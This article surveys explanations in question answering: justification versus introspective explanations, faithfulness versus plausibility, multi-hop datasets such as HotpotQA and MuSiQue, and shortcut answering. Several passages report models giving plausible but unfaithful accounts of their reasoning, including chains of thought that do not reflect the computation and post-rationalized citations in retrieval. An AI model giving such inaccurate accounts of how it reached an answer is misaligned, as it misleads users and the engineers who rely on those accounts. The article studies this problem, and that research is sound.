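# Introspective and justification explanations in question answering, and whether generated explanations reflect a model's reasoning

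## Questions that need several facts, and what an explanation of the answer can contain

In question answering, a computer program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In much of the research, the program also receives text to answer from, and the task is then called machine reading comprehension. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) lists the forms that the text and the answer can take. The text can be a single passage, a set of passages, a longer document or an open collection that the program has to search. The answer can be a phrase copied from the text, a choice from a list of candidates, or free-form wording.

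Many of these programs return an explanation along with the answer. Researchers call it a justification explanation if it gives evidence for the answer, usually the sentences that support it, and an introspective explanation if it describes how the program reached the answer. A program can give good evidence for an answer along with a false description of how it reached that answer.

### A question with two hops

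*RC-QED* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) introduces a dataset of reasoning steps written by people. It uses the example question "Which record company released the song Barracuda?" The program gets the question and several encyclopedia articles. One sentence in the articles connects the song to the album *Little Queen*, and another connects the album to its label, Portrait Records. A reader who relies on these two sentences needs both to reach the answer.

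This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires combining two or more facts, often from different documents. Each fact is a hop. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) made the format popular with *HotpotQA*, a collection of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. They call the item that links one fact to the next a bridge entity. Their example is the question of when the singer and songwriter of the band Radiohead was born. A reader first has to work out that this is Thom Yorke and can then look for his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, though the question does not name him. In the "Barracuda" question, the bridge entity is *Little Queen*.

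In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then look something up about it. Other multi-hop questions compare two things, as in "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" A small change in wording can make one article enough to answer the question. Yang and colleagues point out that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" looks like a comparison, but the article on Iron Maiden alone answers it.

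The simplest explanation a program could offer for the answer Portrait Records is the supporting facts, meaning the sentences that contain the evidence. Inoue and colleagues number the sentences in their articles, and for this question the supporting facts are the set {s2, s4}. A set has no order, and the reader has to work out how the sentences fit together, which can take considerable effort. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting facts are five of eight sentences, spread over two paragraphs. A reader still has to notice that the singer in one paragraph and the frontman in the other are both Andrew Wood.

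A derivation does this fitting-together explicitly. It is a short series of statements that leads from the evidence to the answer:

1. Barracuda is on Little Queen.
2. Little Queen was released by Portrait Records.

The derivation names the bridge entity, puts the facts in order and leaves out irrelevant details, such as the month of release. A reader can check each line against the sentence that supports it.

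### Other routes to Portrait Records

A program might follow the derivation, finding the album first and then its label. But the question asks for a record company, and if the articles name only one, a program that looks for any record company will return Portrait Records without using the album. Sugawara and colleagues give a similar case from a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower and goes into the forest. A program might be able to answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" by searching for any place in the passage, though the question seems to test whether the reader followed the events. The same paper also cites earlier work in which large parts of twelve datasets could be answered using little more than the first few words of the question and its similarity to the text.

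A language model may also answer from recall. "Barracuda" was a hit, so the model has very probably seen the song and its label many times in its training text, and may return Portrait Records even without any of the articles.

The example comes from Inoue and colleagues, who built a program that turns the articles into a network of names linked by phrases from the text. For this question, the network has two paths from the song to the label. One goes through *Little Queen*, and the other links "Barracuda" directly to Portrait Records with the phrase "was released in May 1977 on". So even a program that works strictly from the text can reach the label without going through the bridge entity.

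All of these routes lead to the same answer, and they can all lead to the same explanation. Suppose the explanations come from a separate component trained on human-written ones. People given this question and answer write the two-step derivation, so the component will tend to write it too, whichever route the answering component took. A reader who sees only the answer and the derivation cannot tell the routes apart.

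A model can also use more than one route at once. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the square root of 144. A model might recognize 12 × 12 = 144 as a memorized fact, apply a procedure for square roots and match the problem to similar ones from training, all at the same time. Similarly, recall could make Portrait Records a likely answer before the articles have any effect, and the articles could then make it even more likely. In that case, the answer may not have come from any single route.

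### How a language model writes an answer and its reasons

The programs that now answer most questions are language models, which produce answers and explanations by the same procedure. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this procedure as a loop. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software selects one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

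If the model gives its answer before its reasons, "Portrait Records" is already part of its input when it produces the first word of the explanation. The explanation is then a likely continuation of a text that contains the question, the articles and the answer. It may describe the computation that led to the answer, but nothing in the generation process requires it to.

A language model can also write reasoning text before its final answer, either because the user asked for it or because developers trained the model to do so. This text is called a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical response, the model notes that the perimeter is the sum of the three sides and that one side is missing. It applies Pythagoras' theorem, 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds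 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Each line becomes input for the next, so once the model has written "13" it can use that number in the final sum.

For the "Barracuda" question, a chain of thought would probably consist of the two statements of the derivation, followed by the answer. Because the statements come first, they can influence the answer, but they don't have to. If the question alone already makes Portrait Records by far the most likely answer, the model could write the two statements and give the answer it would have given without them. How often this happens presumably depends on the difficulty of the question. Barez and colleagues report other researchers' view that on hard enough problems the written steps are part of the computation, since the model cannot reach the answer without them. The "Barracuda" question, which asks for the label of a famous song, is much easier than those problems.

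### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for this gap come from research on explaining machine-learning models, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines them most clearly. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

The two-step derivation is plausible whatever the program did, but it is faithful only to the extent that the program went from song to album to label. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For a program that looks for any record company, the faithful explanation would be "Portrait Records is the only record company in these articles". Few people would accept that as a good reason, and a panel of judges would rate it well below the derivation.

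Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. This holds for a person who only reads the explanation, though somebody might come to understand one decision by experimenting on the model without understanding the model in general. A reader would give the derivation for "Barracuda" the same high mark whichever route the model took, so the mark cannot show which route it was. Jacovi and Goldberg object for the same reason to scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people. Such a comparison rewards a model for doing what people think it should have done, and an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong.

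Usefulness is also a poor test of whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the system decides.

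They also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input, rather than treated as a yes-or-no property. An explanation in human terms approximates a much more complicated process, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method will therefore find one. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Within question answering, a two-step derivation might describe a model quite well on obscure songs, where the model can't recall the answer, and badly on hits.

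Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more exactly for chains of thought. A faithful explanation has to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but it need not cover every internal computation. If replacing a step with its negation ("Barracuda is not on Little Queen") does not change the model's answer, the step was causally irrelevant. They also list logical soundness, though they concede that it is not a strict requirement, because a true account of bad reasoning will contain its mistakes.

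Faithfulness remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still builds on the same distinction, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models.

### Who needs which kind of explanation

Somebody who only wants to know which company released "Barracuda" does not need a faithful explanation. The two supporting sentences are enough to establish the answer, provided that they are real and the source is reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is false as a description of the model, but a doctor can still use it to check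 the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues add that such an explanation may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors that would show up only in the actual computation.

Someone who wants to predict what the program will do next needs to know which route it relies on. Two small edits to the articles can distinguish the routes, because Heart had an earlier label, Mushroom Records. The table gives the answer to expect from a program that relies on only one route.

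| Route | Articles altered to give Mushroom Records as the label of *Little Queen* | Sentence added about Heart's earlier label, Mushroom Records |
|---|---|---|
| From song to album, then from album to label | Mushroom Records | Portrait Records |
| Any record company in the articles | Mushroom Records | Either company |
| Recall from training | Portrait Records | Portrait Records |

A user who believed the derivation would expect the first row every time. An engineer repairing the program would make the same mistake and might spend weeks improving how it links songs to albums, even though it never uses the link. Barez and colleagues imagine a similar problem in a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. If the accompanying explanation reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the wrong fault. Jacovi and Goldberg see danger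 when a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind in that case, because its faithfulness has legal consequences.

Researchers often treat a model's stated reasoning as its real process. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and found 217 in which a method or safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. The overall figure is best read as an estimate because the language model GPT-4o did the initial sorting from excerpts, and the medical sample is small.

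## Introspective and justification explanations: where the terms come from and how their meaning shifted

In 2016, researchers on image recognition used "introspective explanation" for a description of what happens inside a network. In a question-answering dataset from 2019, the term covers derivations that people wrote, such as the two statements about "Barracuda" and *Little Queen*. So in research on question answering, the term does not always mean an account of how a program reached its answer.

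An older form of the contrast comes from expert systems, programs that made decisions by applying rules from human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, reports that many early systems explained a decision by putting their rules into words. These explanations proved inadequate, so developers began to add justifications, meaning arguments for the decision. The review also warns that justification can shift toward persuasion.

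Stating a rule in words at least described the program accurately, because the program had applied that rule. A neural network has no such rules. It computes with a very large number of numerical values, so explaining its output means either describing that computation or arguing for the output in other terms.

### Red eyes and filter 2

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the two kinds of explanation with a photo of a western grebe, a water bird. A justification explanation would be that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. An introspection explanation would be that it is one because "filter 2 has a high activation". A filter is a part of an image-recognition network that responds to a particular visual pattern, and its activation is the strength of the response. A reader can check the photo for red eyes, but checking the activation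 of filter 2 requires access to the network.

They chose to generate justifications, reasoning that people who don't know how such networks work may find them more useful. Their program first predicts the species. A text generator then uses the image features and the predicted species to write a sentence about the bird. The phrase "This is a western grebe because" comes from a template, and the generator writes the rest.

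Two training signals shape the sentence. One rewards the generator for predicting the words of human descriptions of the same photo. The people who wrote these descriptions were describing birds and had not been asked to explain a classification. The other signal is a reward for naming distinctive features:

R(w) = p(C | w)

Here w is the generated sentence, C is the correct species, and p is the probability that a separate text classifier assigns to C from the sentence alone. "This is a white bird with grey wings" earns a low reward because it fits many species. Neither signal measures whether the features in the sentence are the ones that led the image classifier to its label.

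The method worked by its own standard. The text classifier identified the species from 59% of the generated sentences, compared with 22% of those from a model that only described the photo. Two experienced bird watchers compared five versions of the system on 91 photos and narrowly gave the full version the best average rank (2.78, with the others between 2.92 and 3.22).

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the generator deliberately wrong labels. When it received a photo of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colorful bird, it mentioned colors not in the photo. So the generated sentence depends partly on the answer it is supposed to support. Hendricks and colleagues left explaining a network's internal mechanism to future work.

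### Two attention maps for one answer

The distinction reached question answering through work on questions about images. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) defines introspective explanations as ones that reflect a network's decision process. Justification explanations discuss evidence for the decision as a person would, without necessarily reflecting that process. In one example, the paper's program is asked what a person in a photo is doing and answers "Skiing". The introspective explanation is that the program focused on a particular region of the photo when producing that answer, and the justification is that the person is on a snowy hill wearing skis.

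The program produces both. It divides the photo into a 14 × 14 grid and computes a weight for each cell, which together form an attention map. It multiplies each cell's image features by the cell's weight, adds up the results, and predicts the answer from this sum and the question. Another component then takes the question, the photo and the answer, computes a new attention map and writes the justification. It learned to do this from sentences in which people had completed a "because" clause for a given answer.

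The first map can reasonably be called introspective, since the answer depends on it. It is only a partial account, though, because it shows where the features came from but not which ones mattered or how the program combined them.

Park and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that best justify an answer, then compared these regions with the map behind the model's answer and the map behind its justification. On photos of human activities, the justification map had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the marked regions, compared with 0.04 for the answer map. By a separate distance measure, the answer map was further from the human regions than a map spread evenly over the photo. On a second dataset, of questions about photos, the two maps agreed much better with each other. Park and colleagues conclude that answer maps can help people understand and debug a model, but are not always the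 best way to show people evidence they would agree with.

The written justifications are harder to interpret as evidence about the program. In one example, the program is asked "Should we stop?" and wrongly answers no, adding "Because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that the program mistook a red light for a green one, which may be right. But the component that wrote the sentence had already received the answer "no", and a green light is the obvious reason for not stopping, so it could have written the same sentence even if the light had played no part in the answer. On this dataset, almost 30% of the generated justifications for validation questions were exact copies of training sentences.

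A small change between versions of the paper shows how easily the two ideas can be confused. In the earlier abstract, Park and colleagues wrote that people can point to the evidence that "led to their decisions", but in the July 2017 version they changed this to evidence that "supports their decisions". They also wrote in the later version that people's explanations do not necessarily match their initial reasoning.

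### A definition without a network

Biran and Cotton (2017) surveyed the field in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, and some later researchers credit them with the pair of terms. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts their definitions and contrasts interpretability with justification. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made, so somebody who had no part in the decision can still justify it, as a lawyer does for a client.

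Biran also worked with McKeown on justifications for people who use a program's predictions in their own decisions. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) starts from the problem that a prediction is of limited use to a user who cannot justify trusting it. The justification is therefore for the user's trust, and explaining how the program works is only one way to provide it.

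*Commonsense Justification for Action Explanation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) cites this work and that of Park and colleagues. (This is a different group from the Yang, Qi and colleagues who built HotpotQA.) The paper gives shorter definitions, in which an introspective explanation addresses how a decision is made and a justification explanation gathers evidence to support it.

They studied justification with a program that receives a list of facts about a photo, such as "knife on cutting board" or "banana sliced", and has to name the action and select the facts that justify it. To get reference answers, they showed crowd workers 853 photos along with the correct action and kept the facts that at least two of three workers had selected. Most facts did not qualify. For example, photos of feeding came with about 15 relations between objects on average, of which they kept fewer than three.

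The program selects facts twice. To predict the action, it samples several selections of facts, computes the probability of each action from each selection, and averages the results. Another component then uses the facts and the predicted action to select which facts to report. Training pushes the two selection methods toward each other, so the reported facts may well resemble the ones behind the prediction. But the program selects the reported facts after it predicts the action, which fits the definition of justification.

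Hendricks and colleagues had written about how "a model" determines its output, and Park and colleagues about the decision process of "a network". The 2018 wording contains neither word. Yang, Gao and colleagues clearly had an artificial agent in mind, but "how a decision is made" could also describe the reasoning of a person who answers a question.

### Reasoning in the mind of a crowd worker

Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui brought the terms into reading comprehension in their October 2019 preprint *RC-QED*, taking both from Yang, Gao and colleagues. In *RC-QED*, the supporting facts are the justification explanation and the derivation is the introspective explanation. The reference derivations came from crowd workers who had been asked, "What is your reasoning in your mind?", so the introspection was the workers', not a model's.

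*RC-QED* also sorted existing datasets by type of explanation. It classed HotpotQA as justification, along with FEVER, in which the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia and find the sentences that support or refute it. The paper classed CoS-E and e-SNLI as introspective. CoS-E contains explanations that people wrote for answers to commonsense questions. In e-SNLI, people explained in their own words why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper classed its own dataset as both types.

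By the standard of 2016, all five datasets contain justifications. The sentences in CoS-E and e-SNLI are much like the "because" clauses that Park and colleagues collected and called justifications. A dataset written before a model answers the questions can hardly contain anything else, since it can't describe how the model computed its answers. Park and colleagues had also noted that researchers need only data and the model to develop introspective explanations, but must evaluate justifications against examples from people.

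The derivations probably do not record how the workers reached their answers, either. The published version of the paper, *R4C* (2020), includes the workers' instructions, which were to describe "the steps you used to find the answer". For a sample question about the birthday of Barack Obama's wife, the instructions list "Michelle Obama is born on January 17, 1964" as a bad response because it leaves out that she is married to him. According to the instructions, this is obvious to people but not to AIs, so workers should write it down. A worker who went straight to Michelle Obama's birthday therefore had to add a step that they might not have consciously taken. The added step completes the argument, which makes the derivation a better reference answer but a less accurate report of the worker's thoughts.

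In *R4C*, Inoue and colleagues no longer use the word "introspective". They call derivations "explanations that justify predicted answers", which makes derivations justification explanations under the original distinction. The dataset's stated purpose, however, is still to evaluate the internal reasoning of reading-comprehension systems.

The older usage continued in citations. Sugawara and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the distinction and describe an introspective explanation as the derivation of the answer. They say it can include common sense and linguistic knowledge that the text does not state. They think asking for such explanations could help researchers inspect a system's internal reasoning, but note that researchers must consider whether the explanations are faithful.

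Others kept derivations under justification. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, cite Biran and Cotton for the two terms and say that they are studying justification. One of their examples is the question of what the differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The answer is electricity production, and the explanation consists of two facts:

1. Differential heating of air produces wind.
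2. Wind is used for producing electricity.

The bridge is wind, just as *Little Queen* is the bridge in the "Barracuda" question. In *RC-QED*, a connected chain like this would count as introspective. But Storks and colleagues find the facts with a search program that receives both the question and the correct answer. The program doesn't have to answer anything, so there is no decision process for the chain to describe.

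### Form and object

The confusion comes from using one pair of terms for two separate questions. The first is whether the explanation lists pieces of evidence or connects them into a derivation. The second is whether it describes the support for the answer or the process by which the program reached it. Explanations exist for all four combinations of answers.

| | Describes the support for the answer | Describes the program's own process |
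|---|---|---|
| **List of evidence** | The two supporting sentences for "Barracuda" | The photo regions that received the most weight when Park and colleagues' program chose "Skiing" |
| **Connected derivation** | "Barracuda is on Little Queen. Little Queen was released by Portrait Records." | The path from question to answer to which the *RC-QED* program gave the most weight |

Hendricks and colleagues and Park and colleagues separated the two columns. *RC-QED* separated the two rows and kept the old names.

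The example at the bottom right comes from the program that Inoue and colleagues built to go with their dataset. When the program predicts an answer, it gives a weight to each path through its network of names and returns the path with the highest weight as its derivation. This path is a connected chain that contributed to the prediction, but it is not always a good explanation for a reader. One of the published examples makes no sense to a person.

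A reader can usually tell the form of an explanation by looking at it, but not what it explains. The two statements about "Barracuda" read the same whichever route a program took. A language model's chain of thought has the form of a derivation, but that alone does not determine which column it belongs in.

### What a derivation can test

A good argument for asking programs for derivations, whatever they are called, is that a program can select the right sentences without identifying what they contribute. Inoue and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died. One of its supporting sentences states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second fact matters for the question, but a program gets full credit for selecting the sentence even if it relied on the first fact,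 or on a few words that the sentence shares with the question.

To write the derivation, the program has to extract the relevant fact and combine it with others. Some steps also require it to state a relation that the text only implies, such as Andrew Wood's membership in Mother Love Bone. Two simple programs that extracted relations from the supporting sentences did much worse than people at this, so the task seems to require more than finding those sentences.

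Sugawara and colleagues are less interested in how a particular model works than in what a dataset measures. They argue that even a full account of a model's internals would not show this, so they want the task itself to require an explanation. In their story about the princess who climbs out of a tower, a system that says she wandered into the forest should also be able to say who escaped and from where. If it can't, it probably found "forest" by some shortcut.

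This reasoning works better for failures than for successes. If a system cannot say who escaped, it probably did not use that fact. Saying who escaped shows an ability, but the system may still have found the forest by looking for any place in the passage. Likewise, a good derivation shows that a program can put the facts together when asked to, but not that it did so when it answered.

The name "introspective" suggests that an explanation reports how the system reached its answer, and so does the aim of evaluating "internal reasoning". The scoring method in *R4C* cannot support that claim, because it measures how closely a derivation resembles those that people wrote. If a program picked Portrait Records because it was the only record company in the articles, it would get a low score for reporting this truthfully and a high one for writing the two usual statements.

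In *RC-QED*, "introspective" refers to the human-written derivations that the program's output should resemble. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such resemblance is at most a sign of plausibility, so a program could score perfectly on introspective explanations even if none of them were faithful. Readers who know the literature on faithfulness would expect "introspective" to be another word for it, like "fidelity", "transparency" and "accountability", which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the terms researchers have used.

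## Supporting facts and citations: whether the reported evidence was used

The most common explanation for an answer is a list of evidence. In HotpotQA, a program lists the sentences that support its answer, and scoring software compares the list with one made by people. Chatbots that search for documents do something similar when they cite a source for each claim. In both cases, the list can be correct even if the program didn't use the evidence to reach its answer.

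### How HotpotQA collects and scores evidence

Yang and colleagues started from pairs of Wikipedia articles. For about three quarters of the questions, the opening paragraph of one article contained a link to the other, so the linked article could supply the bridge entity. For comparison questions, both articles came from the same list, such as a list of the highest mountains on Earth. Crowd workers read the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences they had used to answer it, which are called the supporting facts.

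In the version of the task that most later studies used, a program receives the two original paragraphs mixed with eight distractors. These are other Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program picked because they share words with the question. The program returns an answer and a set of sentences. Precision is the share of what it returned that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference that it returned. The F1 score combines them:

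F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yang and colleagues score the answer by its words and the evidence by its sentences. For a joint score, they multiply the two precisions together, do the same for the two recalls, and compute F1 from the products.

One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died. The correct answer is "Malfunkshun", and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. If a program answers "rock band Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8, one of its three answer words is correct, as are three of its four sentences.

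| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Evidence | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |
| Joint | 1/4 | 3/5 | 0.35 |

On a stricter measure, exact match, this program would get zero in all three rows.

Yang and colleagues' program had an average F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) of 59.0 for answers, 66.6 for evidence and 41.4 for both together. Crowd workers reached a joint F1 of 82.6 on a sample of questions, but two workers gave exactly the same answer and evidence sentences on only 52% of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing evidence is more subjective than answering.

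A program can get a high joint score by giving the correct answer and the correct evidence, even if its answer does not depend on that evidence. In Yang and colleagues' program, a small classifier decides whether each sentence is a supporting fact. The classifier shares its lower layers with the component that finds the answer, but that component can use any sentence in the ten paragraphs, including those the classifier rejects. Training on the supporting facts did improve the answers slightly, from 56.2 to 58.3 F1.

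Scoring whole sentences also does not show which fact in a sentence a program relied on, as with the earlier sentence about *Return to Olympus*. A program may not need both paragraphs for this question, which asks about a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of "Apple". The first paragraph names a band whose singer was later in Mother Love Bone and died, so a program can answer "Malfunkshun" from that paragraph alone, without finding any mention of "Apple". It could then list sentences from both paragraphs because they contain names from the question.

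### Answers from a single paragraph

Yang and colleagues had estimated from a sample that about 6% of the questions could be answered from one paragraph, but the problem turned out to be common. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a program that cannot combine paragraphs. The program runs BERT, a 2018 language model, on each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

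The program reached 67.1 F1, while the best system in Min and colleagues' comparison reached 69.8. One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve in Congo protects. The program is supposed to identify the animal as the bonobo and then look up its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting with the question word, the program still scored 52.1.

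People can also answer bridge questions when one of the two necessary paragraphs is missing. Graduate students in language processing scored 82.1 F1 on 200 questions under this condition, compared with 87.4 for another group that had all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough.

| What answering the question takes | Share | Example |
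|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? Several universities appear in the paragraphs. |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the paragraphs held such a position. |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company has only one founder. |
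| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Even excluding the questions that better distractors might fix, about a third of the bridge questions needed only one paragraph. But on the comparison questions that clearly required two facts, the one-paragraph program did only about as well as guessing.

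Better distractors are hard to find. When Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with the paragraphs their model was most likely to mistake for the right one, its score fell to 46.8. After the model was trained on questions with such distractors, its score rose to 60.1.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found much the same with single sentences. Their program scores each sentence without using the others and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The question is meant to require linking the family to the Oberoi Group and then the group to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi contains the words "hotel company" and "head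 office", so the program can find it by matching words. They note that the 57.2% figure may be too high, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers and choosing among them may require other sentences.

These experiments show how much of the score a system could get without combining facts, but not how the better systems of the time, which could combine paragraphs, reached their answers.

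### Removing one supporting paragraph at a time

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, developed a test that works on any model for what they call disconnected reasoning (DiRe), which is reaching the right answer to a multi-hop question without combining the facts it was meant to require. One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model should find that the Cold War started in 1947 and use the year to find India. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, the model can find India without the year. It can also find the Cold War paragraph separately, by matching the name, and report both paragraphs as evidence.

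For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test works as follows:

1. Remove one supporting paragraph and run the model on the rest.
2. Put it back, remove the other one, and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence.
4. Merge the two sets of evidence.

The model never has both paragraphs in the same run, so if this procedure gives the right answer, the model did not need to combine them. For example, on the "Barracuda" question, a program that looks for any record company still finds Portrait Records without the paragraph that connects the song to *Little Queen*. Without the paragraph about the label, it finds no company and assigns low confidence to whatever it returns. The test therefore keeps Portrait Records and counts the answer as disconnected.

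Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much of a model's normal score is disconnected by taking the lower of its normal score and its score on the test for each question, then averaging the results. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer score of 71.9 F1, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the disconnected part. The much simpler model from the original HotpotQA paper had about as many points left. On a joint measure of answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet scored 14 points higher than the older model, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts.

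When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the reduced inputs, its merged evidence lists scored 91.2 F1 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. So a model can get a high evidence score by finding each piece separately, without using one to find the other.

Trivedi and colleagues checked the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the test as it did normally, as it should. For a model that can read all the paragraphs together, the test shows only that the model can find the answer with one paragraph missing. The model might still combine the paragraphs when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on partial input, and that the test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. If a model remembers that "Barracuda" is on *Little Queen* and connects this to the paragraph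 about the album's label, it has combined two facts, but the test counts the answer as disconnected.

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a harder version of the task. The model receives each question several times, once with both supporting paragraphs and the other times with at least one missing, and must recognize when the information is insufficient. It gets credit for a question only if it judges all the versions correctly. This requirement lowered the answer score that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

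### Building questions that need every hop

The same group then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset meant to exclude these shortcuts from the start. The paper uses a simple calculation to show why this matters. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can get the last hop right without the earlier ones with probability r. If it follows all k hops, it succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, which is about 0.66 when p = 0.9 and there are four hops. If r is 0.7, the model does better by skipping the first three hops. A good dataset therefore needs r to be lower than pᵏ.

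To do this, they combined existing one-hop questions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Combined, these become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair, they removed the bridge entity, here Sam Nujoma, from the second question and gave the remainder, "Who succeeded ___?", to trained models along with the relevant paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, they usually rejected the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without any text.

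The distractors came from the supporting paragraphs of other questions, so a model could not recognize the right paragraphs by their general character. This had been possible in HotpotQA, where a model given the ten paragraphs but not the question reached 67.6 F1 at identifying the two supporting ones. Trivedi and colleagues also ensured that the training and test questions shared no one-hop questions, answers or supporting paragraphs. The final dataset had about 25,000 questions with two to four hops.

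| F1 score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, people | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Answers, model that reads only one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Answers, model that never has both halves of the evidence | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Supporting paragraphs, model without the question | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| Supporting paragraphs, model that never has both halves of the evidence | 93.0 | 63.4 |

The filter accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. A second version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one hop, and a model gets credit only if it identifies which of the two is answerable. On this version, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3.

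MuSiQue did not remove the shortcuts completely, as the 63.4 for evidence shows. Questions that passed the filter were tested only against the filtering models, which were small by current standards. Trivedi and colleagues checked whether the first question in each pair could be answered from memory, but did not check the second. Current language models have probably been trained on most of Wikipedia, so they can recall many of these answers. MuSiQue is therefore better at preventing shortcuts in the text than at preventing recall.

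### Correct citations and faithful citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents and adds passages from them to a language model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites those passages. The main difficulty with these citations is that the model could write the answer from memory and cite a passage that happens to agree.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a citation's correctness and its faithfulness. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model produces an answer from memory and then attaches a document that seems to support it.

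Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If a model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model produces the answer from memory and then searches for a document that agrees, it may cite the same document, and the citation is correct but not faithful. It may also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, and that citation is incorrect. A reader can notice the incorrect citation but can't tell the faithful one from the one that is only correct, because both point to the same document.

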